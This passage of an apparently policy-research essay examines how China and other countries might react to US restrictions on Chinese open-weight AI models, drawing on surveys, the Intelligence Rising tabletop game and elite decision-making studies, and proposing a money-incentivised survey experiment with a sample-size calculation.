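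- whether defensive measures can be told apart from offensive ones;
- the two countries' economic dependence on each other;
- nuclear weapons;
- the fact that each side's fears feed the other's.

None of these prompts readily reduced the sense of threat. The first is the most relevant to AI because a government would make the same argument for a ban limited to official devices. Much of the Chinese public might therefore see even Australia's DeepSeek order as hostile. But the result doesn't show that all reassurance fails, because reading a survey prompt is very different from watching a government make a concession or open its laboratories to inspection.

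### The Intelligence Rising game

Games let people respond to each other over several rounds, which surveys rarely do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. They compete to develop "radically transformative AI", which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

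Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything from a treaty to a blockade, and divides its research effort among AI technologies. It does so without knowing the other teams' choices, and it can keep its own decisions secret. A facilitator then works out the results from each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power, often rolling dice as well.

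Most games had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, think tanks, university courses and similar groups. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. About half of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, though eight were online. Five games were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually worried about AI. The Chinese government's moves in the games therefore mostly show what Western players expect China to do. The facilitators noticed that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles.

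| What recurred | How far the rules explain it |
|---|---|
| Teams stole model weights or research secrets | Largely: the rules gave teams cyber power and let them act in secret |
| The team or bloc in second place attacked the leader, in quite a few games | Partly: players chose to attack, but power counted towards winning |
| China nationalised AI companies more easily than the United States did | Largely: American attempts had to pass extra checks for political or legal opposition |
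| Government policy lagged behind the technology | Largely: the designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early |
| The Chinese company and government acted as one | Little: players did this without instruction, though they may have been following a stereotype |
| No team delayed its most advanced AI because of safety concerns | Little: facilitators offered the choice in almost every game |

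The attacks by runners-up resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues predict, but in the game they were usually prompted by news that a rival was about to finish its most advanced system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not count how often a rival retaliated just because a government had merged or nationalised its companies, so the games are weak evidence on how others would receive a dominant developer policy. They judge that nationalisation, especially with an international agreement, gave teams the best chance of a safe outcome. Few games got that far, and teams often cheated on the agreements.

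In games where China blockaded Taiwan or otherwise cut off chips, AI development slowed but didn't stop, and relations between the teams got worse. In about a third of the more recent games, access to chips was China's main reason for acting against Taiwan. Open weights aren't scarce like chips, so a team that lost access to a published model would have had much less reason to fight.

The game also leaves out the countries with the most reason to hedge. In early versions, the designers tried adding teams that neither developed nor directly governed advanced AI, but these teams had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome, so the designers settled on four teams. A version with India or France would have needed rules for downloading weights, sharing computers and bargaining for exemptions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that companies that promote open models, such as Mistral and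 Meta, are also hard to represent in the game.

Their account depends heavily on the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper with one colleague. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They call for other teams to design and run their own exercises, and for games in other parts of the world. If players in Beijing and Bangalore also attacked the leader under different rules, the original game's design would be a much less likely explanation for the result.

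### What experts say when asked

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll that asked AI experts whether "we" should ban future open-source models if they "can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". The experts were split. Because the wording strongly favours a ban, the split suggests considerable reluctance to restrict open models.

The question does not specify whose models "we" would ban or how another country might respond. An expert could support a worldwide ban on dangerous weights but oppose a national ban on Chinese ones. The answers also do not show whether respondents worry about relying on American or Chinese AI. A question on dependence would have to name the supplier and the risk, because a hospital might fear losing access to its model while a ministry might fear espionage.

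American specialists on China may also be less hawkish than they sound. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) conducted more than 50 interviews and a survey experiment with nearly 500 foreign policy and national security professionals. They found a wide range of views, but many participants complained of groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. These experts' public statements could therefore exaggerate support for restricting Chinese models.

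### Why opinions, moves and decisions differ

Surveys of the public can offer some evidence about how officials make decisions. Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) analyzed 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference in how the two groups make decisions. But an official who answers a survey bears no more of the consequences than any other respondent, so the similarity may disappear when a decision has real consequences.

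Survey respondents give up nothing by supporting retaliation, while a player in Intelligence Rising who retaliates uses one of two actions for that turn. A government that bans exports reduces its own companies' sales and may also lose a truce or a summit. After the American chip rule of November 2026, China threatened countermeasures but extended the suspension of its mineral bans. A survey that asked Chinese citizens only whether their government should respond would not have measured what Beijing stood to lose by retaliating.

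Kertzer and two co-authors found in *Shooting from the Hip* that quick, intuitive thinking favours retaliation, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. Beijing often issues its protest within a day and takes weeks to decide on a substantial countermeasure. A survey respondent's first reaction may therefore predict the protest better than the countermeasure.

In three large experiments, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) found that deliberating groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that make people hawkish, such as dismissing an offer because a rival made it. Jost and Kertzer, with two colleagues, examined 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and found that aggressive choices became more likely as hawks came to dominate the debate. The American government could therefore restrict Chinese models under one group of advisers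 and leave them alone under another, even if public opinion stayed the same.

Governments can also influence the public opinion that is supposed to constrain them. A University of Hong Kong page, *Faculty members*, describes an experiment in China during the trade war with the United States. Describing the outcome as a win reduced public disapproval of the Chinese government for de-escalating. An American claim of victory could undo this effect, even if the United States was the one backing down. Public anger over a restriction may therefore limit the Chinese government less than it seems to, as long as the United States does not also claim a win.

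### An experiment on open-weight restrictions

A direct test could build on the July 2026 debate over restricting Chinese open-weight models, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. Researchers would recruit adults in China and randomly assign each to read one of four short news reports:

- the United States reviews Chinese open-weight models and leaves them alone;
- it bars them from government devices;
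- it bars all American companies from using them;
- it bars all American companies from using Chinese closed models.

The first group would show how many people would act against the United States anyway, which real events cannot show. Comparing the second and third groups would test whether the amount of harm matters, and comparing the last two groups would test whether openness matters. Half of each group would read that the aim was to protect data, and the other half that it was to help American developers.

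Participants would then choose a response with real money at stake. Each might start with 100 yuan. Doing nothing or protesting would be free. Storing the current weights and preparing an alternative would cost 10 yuan and halve the loss from any later restriction. Retaliating would cost 20 yuan and take 40 from an American participant, who would then decide whether to impose another restriction. That decision would help show whether retaliation deters further restrictions or provokes them.

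The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 10 per cent of the first group retaliate and researchers want to detect a rise to 15 per cent. With the usual standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680 people,

or about 2,700 in all. That is somewhat more than either of Frye's surveys. Testing whether the stated aim changes the effect of a ban would take more people still. A smaller version for former trade officials and company executives would also be useful, but with 100 people in each of two groups it could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 10 to 25 per cent.

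Kertzer and colleagues found that calling a scenario hypothetical made no substantive difference to results, so researchers could tell participants that the news reports are hypothetical instead of deceiving them. They also found that adding context weakened the effects and that the identity of the countries sometimes mattered. The reports should therefore name the United States and China and mention the trade truce, since a scenario without these details would probably exaggerate the desire to retaliate. Some participants could also wait a day before choosing, to help researchers distinguish anger from a settled preference.

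Getting permission for such a survey in China could be difficult, and some respondents might repeat the official position. Researchers could run a reversed version in the United States, where participants would read about Chinese limits on exporting weights. A third version, in India or Germany, could ask participants to choose between American, Chinese and domestic suppliers instead of asking about retaliation. To study a dominant developer policy, researchers could have participants read that the US government had merged its leading AI laboratories, instead of reading about a ban.

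The results would still describe how individuals behave with small sums at stake. Myrick and Wang, in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, paired a survey experiment in China with a study of how rival governments responded to an episode of American partisan conflict. Researchers could make a similar comparison here by publishing their predictions before the next restriction and checking them against Beijing's response. If participants retaliated only after the company-wide ban, for example, and China then answered another ban on government devices with costly retaliation, that would count against the experiment.
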